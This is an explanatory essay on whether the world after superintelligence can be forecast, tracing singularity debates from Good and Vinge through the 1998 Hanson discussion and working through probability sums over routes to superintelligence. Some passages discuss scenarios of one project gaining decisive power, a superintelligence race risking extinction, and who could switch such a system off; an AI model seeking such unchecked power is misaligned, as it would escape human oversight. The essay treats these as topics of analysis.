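# Forecasting the world after superintelligence when the technology and society before it are unknown

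## What the singularity is said to hide from view

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which people, or machines they have built, create a superintelligence, meaning a biological or artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. On the usual account, the world then changes faster and in ways that are harder to understand. Authors disagree about which of these features defines the term. AISafety.info, a project that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that the word has been used inconsistently and that people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend) no longer use it much.

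The idea of the singularity comes with a claim that nobody living before it can say much about the world after it. People have defended this claim on quite different grounds and often switch between them, so it helps to know where the claim came from.

### From Good's machine to Vinge's wall

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them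 how to keep it under control.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his own theory of how brain cells form working groups would partly explain its behaviour. He did not guess about the machines after it, because ultraintelligent machines would design those: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society in an unimaginable way, and he put the odds of an ultraintelligent machine being built in the twentieth century at better than even. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about neural circuitry looks much better, since today's strongest AI systems are artificial neural networks.

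The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, first applied the word to superhuman intelligence in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. He lists the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He gave the full statement ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

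Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways in which it might come about:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
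- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Each of these routes to superintelligence would have its own prerequisites, meaning the technologies, institutions and social conditions in place when superintelligence arrives. Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which every route except the biological one largely depends on. He grouped networks and human-computer interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought this a much easier route than building an artificial mind from scratch.

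Vinge used an analogy to argue that change would be fast. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, because possible solutions have to be tried out in the world itself. Humans can simulate them in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

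The case for unknowability is harder to state precisely. Vinge bases part of it on the experience of fellow writers of technically careful science fiction, who had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even interplanetary ones seemed to belong to an era after humans. These writers' difficulty imagining the future is not very strong evidence about the future itself.

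Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running at higher speed, from strong superhumanity, which differs in kind. He suggested that running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life might still produce no human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves, grow or shrink to fit a problem, and communicate through channels far richer than speech. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas depend on minds being separate and unchanging. These are all claims about the world after the singularity, so Vinge evidently could foresee something about it.

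### The claims inside the word

The first long argument over unpredictability was in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted a version under the same title in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

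Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used his comment to take the word apart. He found three claims in it:

- **Verticality:** technological change becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody or something creates a mind well beyond the human.
- **Unpredictability:** people now cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

Bostrom pointed out that the claim of unpredictability is very strong, since it asserts that we cannot know about the later world, not just that we know little about it. He also asked what we should say if change turned out to be very fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted the results perfectly well. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had been mistaken about its nature. Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people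 did not talk past each other. In a 1997 message headed *Re: Black Goo*, he had already proposed keeping "singularity" for the burst of change and calling the limit on foresight "the horizon".

Hanson accepted that a wider variety of minds would probably appear within a century, but doubted that they would bring the explosive growth Vinge described. He gave two reasons in the list discussion, which survives in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). First, rates of progress rose greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while the human brain ran at the same speed. Second, computers then became enormously faster, but progress did not speed up much. Hal Finney answered that computers might simply have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power for the effect to show. His reply is reasonable, but it only defends the possibility of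 an explosion, and Hanson was asking for a reason to expect one.

One can also accept very fast change and reject the claim that the singularity hides what comes after it. Working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the singularity and found that even small increasing returns, where output rises more than in proportion to inputs, tend to produce radical growth in them. Growth would also probably become extremely rapid if people could copy mental capital, as they could with AI or with brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a particular human brain as software). Anyone who trusts these models is already predicting something about the world after the singularity.

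In the 1998 discussion, the Australian writer Damien Broderick relayed three meanings of the singularity that Anders Sandberg had distinguished earlier. In the transcension, people become more than human, by augmentation or by moving into computers, and end up as something completely different and unknowable. In the second, much calmer picture, progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to level off. The prediction horizon is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

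Of these, only the prediction horizon is purely about the observer, since it depends on where somebody stands and how far they can see. A forecaster in 2020 may have a different horizon from a forecaster in 1990. The transcension concerns what people turn into, and the inflexion point concerns the shape of a curve. Vinge agreed that the horizon was part of what he had meant. He said he had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity and mathematics to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. He did not mean that anything had to become infinite, a point he repeated in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. This is much milder than the opaque wall, because it leaves room for a more complicated description that perhaps somebody can write.

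People who use "singularity" for several ideas at once can contradict themselves. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI safety researcher, sorted singularity thinking into three schools by what they stress: accelerating change, the limit on prediction, and the intelligence explosion. He argued that the schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is denying that the future becomes unpredictable once such AI arrives.

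### What Vinge was prepared to defend

Vinge reported that critics in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level artificial mind. The 1998 commentators mostly didn't contest that possibility, but disputed the claim that the world after the singularity is unknowable. Several rejected his comparison of humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson on this point, though his intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim. He proposed a more modest starting position, that the creation of superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

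"Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so it is compatible with predicting some features of the later world and missing others. It gives no reason to treat everything after the first superhuman mind as unpredictable. The phrase is also rather vague, which annoyed Hanson. When Vinge told the list that his two points left the form of the later world "not at all specified or restricted", Hanson gave up on the focused debate he had wanted. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

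Hanson's complaint is partly fair, but the message that provoked it, which Finney and colleagues preserve, is more informative than he allowed. In it, Vinge sorted the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff (a very abrupt transition) and a soft takeoff (a gradual one), with many mechanisms for each. He added two routes to his 1993 list, both of which had impressed him since: the evolution of finely distributed computer systems, and "Metaman", a picture of humanity and its machines growing, probably gently, into a single larger organism. He also declined to rule out brain emulation.

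Vinge then ranked these futures by likelihood in September 1998, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff through distributed systems first, which would transform the world abruptly. Second was the opposite outcome, in which no singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third.

### Two obstacles, and only one of them is about minds

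That ranking does not depend on superhuman thought being incomprehensible. Vinge could not say what the later world would be like partly because he did not know which earlier world would lead to it. A forecaster faces two separate obstacles. The later mind may be beyond our understanding (the problem of the unknown mind), and we do not know what the world that produces it will be like (the problem of the unknown starting point).

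Suppose somebody solved the problem of the unknown mind with a theory that predicts what will follow from a full description of a superintelligence and the world it starts in. To use the theory today, they would still have to fill in the description. They would need to know whether the mind is a trained program, an emulated brain or an enhanced human being, who made it and for what purpose, whether factories can already build whatever it designs, and which governments or firms could stop it. The theory cannot supply these facts, because they depend on inventions and decisions that nobody has made yet.

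Vinge and Bostrom both suggested that what humans do before the singularity could shape what follows, but neither treated this as a limit on forecasting. Vinge wrote that even the largest avalanche has a small trigger and that humans are free to set the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. In a 1998 message to the list, Bostrom suggested that several paths after the singularity may be possible, and that human choices made before it might determine which one becomes real. He offered this as a reason to study the possibilities, but it also means that predicting which path will become real requires predicting those choices.

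The difference between the two obstacles is easiest to see with two kinds of forecast. A conditional forecast says what would follow, or how probably, if a stated condition held. An unconditional forecast says how probable an outcome is, averaged over all the conditions that might hold. For example, a traveller who has to change trains might have a 95% chance of making her connection if the first train runs on time and a 20% chance if it runs late. Those are conditional forecasts. If the train is on time four days out of five, her unconditional chance is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80%. Even if she knew the station perfectly, she could not work out that 80% without knowing how often the train is late.

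For an outcome *O* after superintelligence, and possible routes *r* (each with its prerequisites), the same sum reads:

$$P(O) = \sum_r P(O \mid r)\,P(r)$$

The unknown mind makes it hard to estimate P(*O* | *r*), the chance of the outcome given a route, while the unknown starting point makes it hard to estimate P(*r*), the chance of the route, and may also leave routes off the list. If the unlisted routes have a combined probability of 30%, then even a perfect analysis of the others can only narrow P(*O*) to a range 30 percentage points wide. Such omissions are a realistic concern, since Vinge's list grew from four mechanisms to six in five years. People often cannot estimate the probability of what is missing, or cannot agree on the probabilities of what they have listed, a condition called deep uncertainty.

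The two obstacles are partly linked. Vinge thought that brain emulation, in its most conservative form, would produce only weak superhumanity, meaning recognisably human minds running fast. If so, a mind reached by that route would be much less mysterious than one reached by some others, and learning which route is taken would help with both problems.

The more the conditional forecasts differ, the more an unknown starting point weakens the overall forecast. If an outcome had about a 60% chance on every route to superintelligence, a forecaster could answer 60% without knowing anything about which route the world will take. If the chance were 5% on one route and 95% on another, that forecaster's answer could fall anywhere between the two.

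## How the outcome depends on the technology and society that come first

Anyone who argues that the world after superintelligence is unpredictable because the world before it is unknown has to show that the earlier technology and society would change the outcome substantially. The 1998 commentators were mostly arguing with Vinge about how fast and how strange the change would be, not trying to show this. But many of their forecasts depend on conditions in the world beforehand, and those conditions make a fairly good list: which technology arrives first, how many superintelligences there are and how far ahead they are, how fast their ideas can be carried out in factories and laboratories, who owns them, and what their builders value.

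### Which technology arrives first

In the comments Hanson collected, Bostrom singled out superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important technologies. By nanotechnology he meant mature molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble almost any object from molecules. He thought it was unclear which would come first, and he worked through each case.

If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, Bostrom expected it to develop nanotechnology quickly. The most radical changes would have to wait until then, so the Earth would not turn into a giant computer within a few days. He thought important features of the world might still change very quickly, especially if we count thinking and experience among them.

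Bostrom expected that if nanotechnology came before superintelligence, progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998, though without a singularity. People would own factories that could build nearly anything, but they would still have to design what to build, and designing complex machines and medical instruments is a huge job. Vinge agreed, writing that without superintelligence, tools and design problems would grow so complex that overall progress would level off.

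Bostrom did not expect this stage to last, because nanotechnology would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. His intuition was that neural networks or genetic algorithms (programs that improve by variation and selection) would then produce a superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved very hard to write, people could emulate outstanding human brains and run them at high speed, provided that was feasible by then. The first superintelligences would then be people in a recognisable sense. If emulation also failed, superintelligence would be delayed.

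The order therefore affects what kind of mind comes first and what it can do in its early years, but it is less clear whether the order has lasting effects. Bostrom believed that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. If so, two worlds that began in opposite orders might look alike a few decades later. The order would matter in the long run only if something hard to reverse, such as a war, happened before the second technology arrived. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay about his beliefs in 1997, Yudkowsky recalls fearing that nanoweapons would arrive before superintelligence and threaten the survival of intelligent life from Earth. The first minds might also decide which minds come next, and emulated people might decide differently from a trained program.

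Superintelligence also might not bring nanotechnology. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond the human level, that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. It might never manage to rearrange matter at will with tiny robots or upload human brains. In that case, superintelligence without nanotechnology, which Bostrom treated as a passing stage, could be permanent.

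### How many there are, and how far ahead

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, wrote in his 1998 comment that the speed of change would depend strongly on how many superintelligences were at work and how much they outperformed everyone else. He thought a few human-like minds running very fast would make little difference to the world, while millions of them working together would bring impressively swift improvements, though still no sudden break.

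The number of superintelligent minds depends heavily on which technology produces them. Genewein and colleagues count perfect copying among the advantages of digital minds, since anyone with enough computers can duplicate a program along with everything it has learned. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. After another decade at that rate, people could run ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of humans. An emulated brain is also software and could be copied just as easily, but a biologically enhanced person could not.

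More's lone superintelligence therefore fits the biological route fairly well. On the software routes, it would probably be alone only briefly, unless the program needed so much computing power that its owners could run only one copy, or they chose not to copy it. More thought the most likely route was a closer integration of people and machines, and he expected that kind of superintelligence to spread quickly.

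In a comment on how technology spreads, Anders Sandberg asked what it would take for one technology to give its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else. Other technologies would have to be unable to stop it, even by simple means such as hiding or infiltration. The owner would need a long enough lead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, the ability to detect attempts to do so, and the willingness to use the technology even if desperate groups hit back. The United States did not meet all these conditions with nuclear weapons, because it could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought the first owner of superintelligence would probably not meet them all either, since there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and prototypes.

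His argument is persuasive when progress is gradual, but it gets weaker as progress speeds up, because the same lead in months then means a larger gap in capability. If some capability grows tenfold a year, a project six months ahead leads by a factor of about three. If it grows a thousandfold a year, the same project leads by a factor of about thirty. So to tell whether one project could dominate, we would need to know the growth rate as well as the number of projects and the months between them.

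A close race could end no better than one with a runaway leader. Vinge, replying to Sandberg, imagined two states with military programmes, each convinced that whoever first achieved superintelligence would win for good. Each spies on the other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. He thought this might lead to extinction. He considered a slow transition much safer and hoped for one, although he expected a fast one.

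### How fast ideas become things

More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", mainly because institutions would slow a superintelligence down. However fast it thought, it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change much in the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at their slow pace, though it would speed up the whole economy a little. More pointed out that businesses had used computers widely for decades before productivity visibly improved, because firms first had to reorganise their work around them.

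In the list discussion that Finney and colleagues preserve, Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" between people who push ahead and people who hang back. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited economic growth.

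Vinge expected this limit to loosen. He thought the new technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt them even where they had invested enormous sums in the old ones. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that superhumans would still depend on ordinary humans for physical power, Vinge replied that the superhumans would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure.

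The business computers in More's example were tools that people had to learn to use. A superintelligence that could run a company by itself would not have to wait for human managers to reorganise theirs. It would still need land, electricity, materials and probably permits, most of which come from institutions that act slowly.

More also allowed an exception, writing that physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appeared before the superintelligence. Given that exception, he and Vinge disagree less than they seem to. More was describing a superintelligence that arrives in a world with roughly the factories and offices of 1998, while Vinge was describing one that arrives where infrastructure is cheap to replace. Each could be right about his own case. The remaining dispute is over how long a superintelligence that starts in More's world would take to turn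 it into Vinge's.

Genewein and colleagues write that the form and scale of the interfaces through which AI acts on the world will matter greatly, as will legal and regulatory constraints. They leave both out of their forecast, which is a sensible way to keep a long report manageable. But as a result, we cannot tell from their account of the routes to superintelligence alone how fast the world would change afterwards.

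Yudkowsky's forecast in the same 1998 exchange shows how much can depend on such an assumption. He wrote that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme, he could have an intelligence of more than human scientific ability running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. The second estimate depends on factories being able to build a superintelligence's designs almost at once. Yudkowsky, who said he had only an amateur's grasp of that subject, was relying on the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. He added that he knew of nobody who understood all the relevant fields well enough to project the whole curve.

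### Who owns them, and what their builders value

Sandberg's comment also explains how gaps in ownership between groups can grow. If new technology builds on old and appears faster than it spreads, whoever gets one advance early is more likely to get the next one early too. Trade, published research and imitation work against this. Sandberg gave the example of mobile phones, which Swedes nicknamed "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost only the rich had them. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes owned one. Whether superintelligence becomes as widely owned depends on whether copies, and the computers to run them, spread faster than the leaders' systems improve.

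Vinge doubted that the gap would run between rich and poor countries. He thought it might appear all over the world, perhaps city block by city block. He also said that arguments about economic return would have to consider "who (or what)" was receiving it, which allows for superintelligences that own things themselves. Neither he nor Sandberg discussed the legal questions. Whether a superintelligence belongs to one company, a government, anybody with a copy, or itself affects who collects the gains and who may switch it off.

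The builders' values matter too, if a superintelligence keeps the values that people give it. Bostrom thought that it would, barring a serious mistake, and that these values would then largely determine what the world became. But an old argument holds that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and do it, whoever built it.

In 1997, Yudkowsky thought of "should" as something that would bind any mind that worked it out. As he explains in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he had assumed, without noticing, that whatever logic compels an arbitrary mind to act is the same thing that humans mean by "right". He later dropped that assumption. Without it, the outcome also depends on the builders' values and competence, so two equally capable superintelligences could produce very different worlds because different people built them.

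### Yudkowsky's 1998 admission

In a message to the list on 11 September 1998, Yudkowsky said outright that his conclusions depended on which technology led to the singularity, a dependence that the other forecasts mostly imply. He was arguing with Hanson, who wanted to discuss Vinge's concept of the singularity. Yudkowsky answered that the singularity was a real event, and that people's concepts mattered only so far as they described it accurately. His own work described a seed AI, a program that improves itself. If the singularity came about through neurological enhancement instead, he wrote, his description and the conclusions he drew from it would be "totally irrelevant", however rational they had seemed.

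Yudkowsky made this remark in passing, but it is a large concession from someone so sure of himself. A week later he told the list he believed the singularity would happen because he thought he could bring it about himself. The concession has limits. In the same message, he named four features of his version of the singularity: greater-than-human intelligence, unknowability, changes in the basic rules, and positive feedback. He thought most high-level flaws in Vinge's version would also be flaws in his own. He evidently expected some broad features to hold even if the singularity came about by a different route, but did not expect his detailed conclusions to.

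Yudkowsky later gave up much of what he believed in 1998. In his 1997 AI proposals, he had argued that it was reasonable to press on without complete knowledge. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he looked back at those proposals in late 2002 and realised that the risk he had wanted to accept would have killed him. He also stopped believing that the outcome was bound to be good as long as humanity survived to see it.

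He still held to the concession about routes after he gave up these beliefs. A reader's comment under the essay quotes him in December 2002 saying that he would like research organisations to pursue human intelligence enhancement, if anyone would fund it with at least a hundred million dollars a year to start. Much later, The Trajectory published an interview with him as *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. If he considers one route safer than another, he must think that the outcome depends on the route.

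### Working the sum

The five prerequisites combine into many possible starting worlds. If each could take only three forms, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Mitchell Porter, one of the 1998 commentators, proposed setting out such possibilities in a grid. The real number of distinct cases is smaller because the prerequisites depend on one another. For example, software brings copying, and early nanotechnology brings fast factories. Four combinations are enough for the arithmetic.

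This example considers two routes to superintelligence, trained software and brain emulation, and two kinds of institution, permissive ones that let new technology spread freely and restrictive ones that hold it back. Let *E* be the outcome that most of the world's industry has been rebuilt ten years after the first superintelligence, and *F* the outcome that the world uses more energy by then than it did before. All the numbers below are illustrations of how the sum behaves, not estimates.

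| Starting world | Chance of *E* | Chance of *F* | Equal weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, permissive institutions | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Software, restrictive institutions | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Emulation, permissive institutions | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Emulation, restrictive institutions | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The unconditional forecast is the same sum as before, *P*(*E* | *r*) × *P*(*r*) added up over the four starting worlds. With equal weights, *E* has a probability of (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.50, and *F* has (0.85 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.80. Suppose new evidence favors the first starting world and shifts the weights to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The forecast for *E* rises to 0.63 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.74, while the forecast for *F* rises only to 0.83. Because each forecast is a weighted average, *E* must stay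 between 0.10 and 0.90 and *F* between 0.75 and 0.85, whatever the weights. Two forecasters who use these conditional probabilities but disagree completely about the starting world can therefore differ by at most 0.10 on *F*.

The probability of 0.50 for *E* reflects uncertainty about the prerequisites. A forecaster who learned that the first starting world was the real one would raise it to 0.90, so 0.50 doesn't mean that nothing is known about *E*. The uncertainty will shrink as the prerequisites become known.

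### Adding a share for unlisted routes

The example assumes that one of the four starting worlds must be the real one. Nobody is entitled to assume that about superintelligence. Let *u* be the probability that the world takes a route missing from the list, *p* the probability of *E* if it takes a listed route, and *q* the probability of *E* if it takes an unlisted one. Then

$$P(E) = (1-u)\,p + u\,q$$

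The value of *q* is hard to estimate because it depends on the consequences of something nobody has thought of. Without some further argument, *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, so *P*(*E*) could be anywhere from (1 − *u*)*p* to (1 − *u*)*p* + *u*. With illustrative values of 0.4 for *u* and, as before, 0.50 for *p*, *P*(*E*) lies between 0.30 and 0.70.

The width of this interval is *u*, whatever the value of *p*. Suppose research settled every question about the listed routes and showed that if the world takes one of them, it will be software with permissive institutions. Then *p* would rise to 0.90 and *E* would lie between 0.54 and 0.94, an interval still 0.40 wide. If *u* had been zero, the same research would have changed the forecast from 0.50 to 0.90, with no interval around either number.

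This is why the claim of an inherent limit has to rest on the unlisted share, *u*. Disagreement about the listed routes can be severe, as it was in 1998, but it comes from ordinary ignorance, which people can reduce by research or by waiting to see which technologies arrive. Studying the listed routes does not change *u*, though someone may reduce it by thinking of a missing route and adding it to the list. But some routes may depend on discoveries that nobody has made, and if the philosopher Karl Popper was right that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge, we could not add those routes today, however hard we tried.

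The unlisted share also makes *F* less certain than it looked. With *u* at 0.4, the probability of *F* lies between 0.48 and 0.88, an interval as wide as the one for *E*. Agreement among the listed routes is not, by itself, evidence about the others. A reason to expect *F* whatever the route could narrow the interval. If it showed that *q* for *F* was between 0.7 and 0.9, the interval would shrink to between 0.76 and 0.84. A forecaster who knows only that the listed routes agree, and not why, can't claim this narrower range.

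Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events*, considered decisions whose possible outcomes include events that the decision maker cannot foresee. He proposed valuing similar events similarly, and showed that this amounts to assigning probabilities to sets of foreseen events instead of to each event separately. A forecaster could likewise suppose that an unlisted route will probably resemble some group of listed ones, and use that group to narrow *q*. Whether this helps depends on how much the unlisted routes differ from the listed ones, which the forecaster doesn't know.

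### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has studied a similar gap in science. Scientists often support a theory by showing that it fits the evidence better than its rivals, but they can only compare it with rivals somebody has thought of. If an equally good theory exists that nobody has thought of, the winner will seem better supported than it is. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and summarises it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

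Stanford's evidence comes from the history of science. Mechanics went from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, then the modern one. He argues that the evidence available when each earlier theory was accepted also strongly supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. He finds the same pattern in almost every field of science and infers that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too. He concedes that history gives only fallible evidence for this, and several philosophers have criticised the inference.

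A forecaster who assigns all the probability to the listed routes is predicting that nothing else will happen, but an unlisted route can become real without anyone having described it beforehand. Scientific theories can also have undiscovered rivals, and a common response is that we need not doubt our best theory until somebody produces a serious alternative. That may be reasonable in science, where researchers can keep using a theory while nobody has a better one, but it doesn't carry over well to forecasting.

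The analogy is imperfect because Stanford's alternatives are rival explanations of evidence that already exists, whereas routes to superintelligence are things people might do. Most of these routes would leave signs, such as laboratories and prototypes, some time before they succeeded, so the unlisted share should fall as superintelligence gets closer. A forecaster in 1965 had more reason to worry about missing routes than a forecaster today, who can inspect the systems companies are building.

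### How large the unlisted share might be

Physicists also have to allow for explanations that nobody has conceived. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) models belief in supersymmetry, the proposal that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. It includes a probability for unconceived explanations and bases a modest value on past experience in similar contexts. Optimists and pessimists about supersymmetry can then disagree about how likely such explanations are. The past offers less guidance about superintelligence because there is no record of earlier superintelligences.

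One argument for a small *u* is that people have looked for other routes and not found them. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) examines this kind of reasoning about theories. Scientists are more likely to find no alternatives if few exist, so their failure is some evidence that few exist. But they might also fail because they were not diligent or clever enough. The argument is especially weak for the early lists of routes to superintelligence, since few people were searching and Vinge kept finding more.

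Experimental evidence also suggests that people underrate what is missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and one branch for all other problems. People were quite insensitive to what the experimenters left out. If people overlook missing causes of something as familiar as a car that won't start, they probably do no better with routes to superintelligence. The experiment suggests that a forecaster's first guess at *u* will be too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

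A forecaster can make *u* look smaller by using broad categories. The first item on Vinge's 1993 list, "Computers become superhumanly intelligent", covers almost any program that anyone might write, including today's trained neural networks. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model that assesses whether systems are conscious by averaging over a list of theories of consciousness. The model's makers think that many theories nobody has conceived would fit under the general positions already on the list.

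However, broad categories make unlisted possibilities harder to see. The chance of *E* given "a superintelligent computer" is an average over all the ways of building one, including ways that nobody has imagined, so the unlisted share is now inside *P*(*E* | *r*). Genewein and colleagues list four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. One is a shift to a new paradigm, such as a completely novel architecture, and they consider such shifts and their effects near impossible to predict. Although this pathway is listed, the sum has to treat it like an unlisted one because nobody knows its *q*.

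No source here supports an unlisted share of 0.4 over one of 0.1 or 0.6. The consciousness model's developers considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" to stand for everything they had missed, but they could not settle how probable it was or what it would predict. They present their averages as an assessment in light of current theories, and suggest that anyone who thinks the list covers too little should use the results for each theory separately. A forecaster of superintelligence can likewise say that *E* has a probability of 0.50 if the world takes one of the listed routes, which stays correct whatever the value of *u*.

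## Can the inventions and institutions that come first be foreseen?

Estimating the likelihood of each route to superintelligence requires predicting inventions and decisions that haven't been made yet. Karl Popper argued that this is logically impossible. He was arguing against Marxism, but his argument applies equally well to technology. However, it proves less than he hoped. People have also checked many forecasts made decades ago, and the forecasts of inventions look more accurate than the forecasts of what societies would do with them.

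### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course, which he called historicism. The preface contains an argument in five steps, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
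2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicists have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

Few people would deny that knowledge influences history, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that we cannot predict how knowledge will grow. Popper's informal reason was that we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found this convincing but accepted that it was not a proof. He offered a proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), arguing that no scientific predictor, human or calculating machine, can use scientific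 methods to predict its own future results.

This limit applies to predicting one's own discoveries. A chemistry teacher can often predict what her students will discover in next week's lab because she already knows it. No forecaster has that advantage over humanity as a whole, because a discovery that is new to everyone is also new to the forecaster.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting the idea to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because predicting it requires explaining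 the concept, and explaining the concept amounts to inventing it.

### What an invention does and how it works

MacIntyre's forecaster fails to predict the invention of the wheel because he invents it by describing it. He could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, which requires no concepts beyond loads and effort. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions a real case in which some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. They could do this because they described the invention by what it would do.

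The objection preferred in the Mises Wire essay is more direct. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and don't have now, so by definition we have none of it now. That doesn't mean our guesses about what people will later accept as science must be wrong, because a guess that comes true falls outside the definition. Nor does it mean that there will be any future knowledge. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor is right about such questions, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any.

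This seems logically correct, but it offers a forecaster little comfort. The essay grants that past discoveries included many that no one anticipated, and that this will probably continue. The unpredictability of knowledge then becomes a generalisation from history, and we can ask how often surprises happen and how much they change. Popper also has to rely on some historicism himself. To conclude from the growth of knowledge that history is unpredictable, he has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and influencing events. This assumption is reasonable, but it is a long-range prediction about society.

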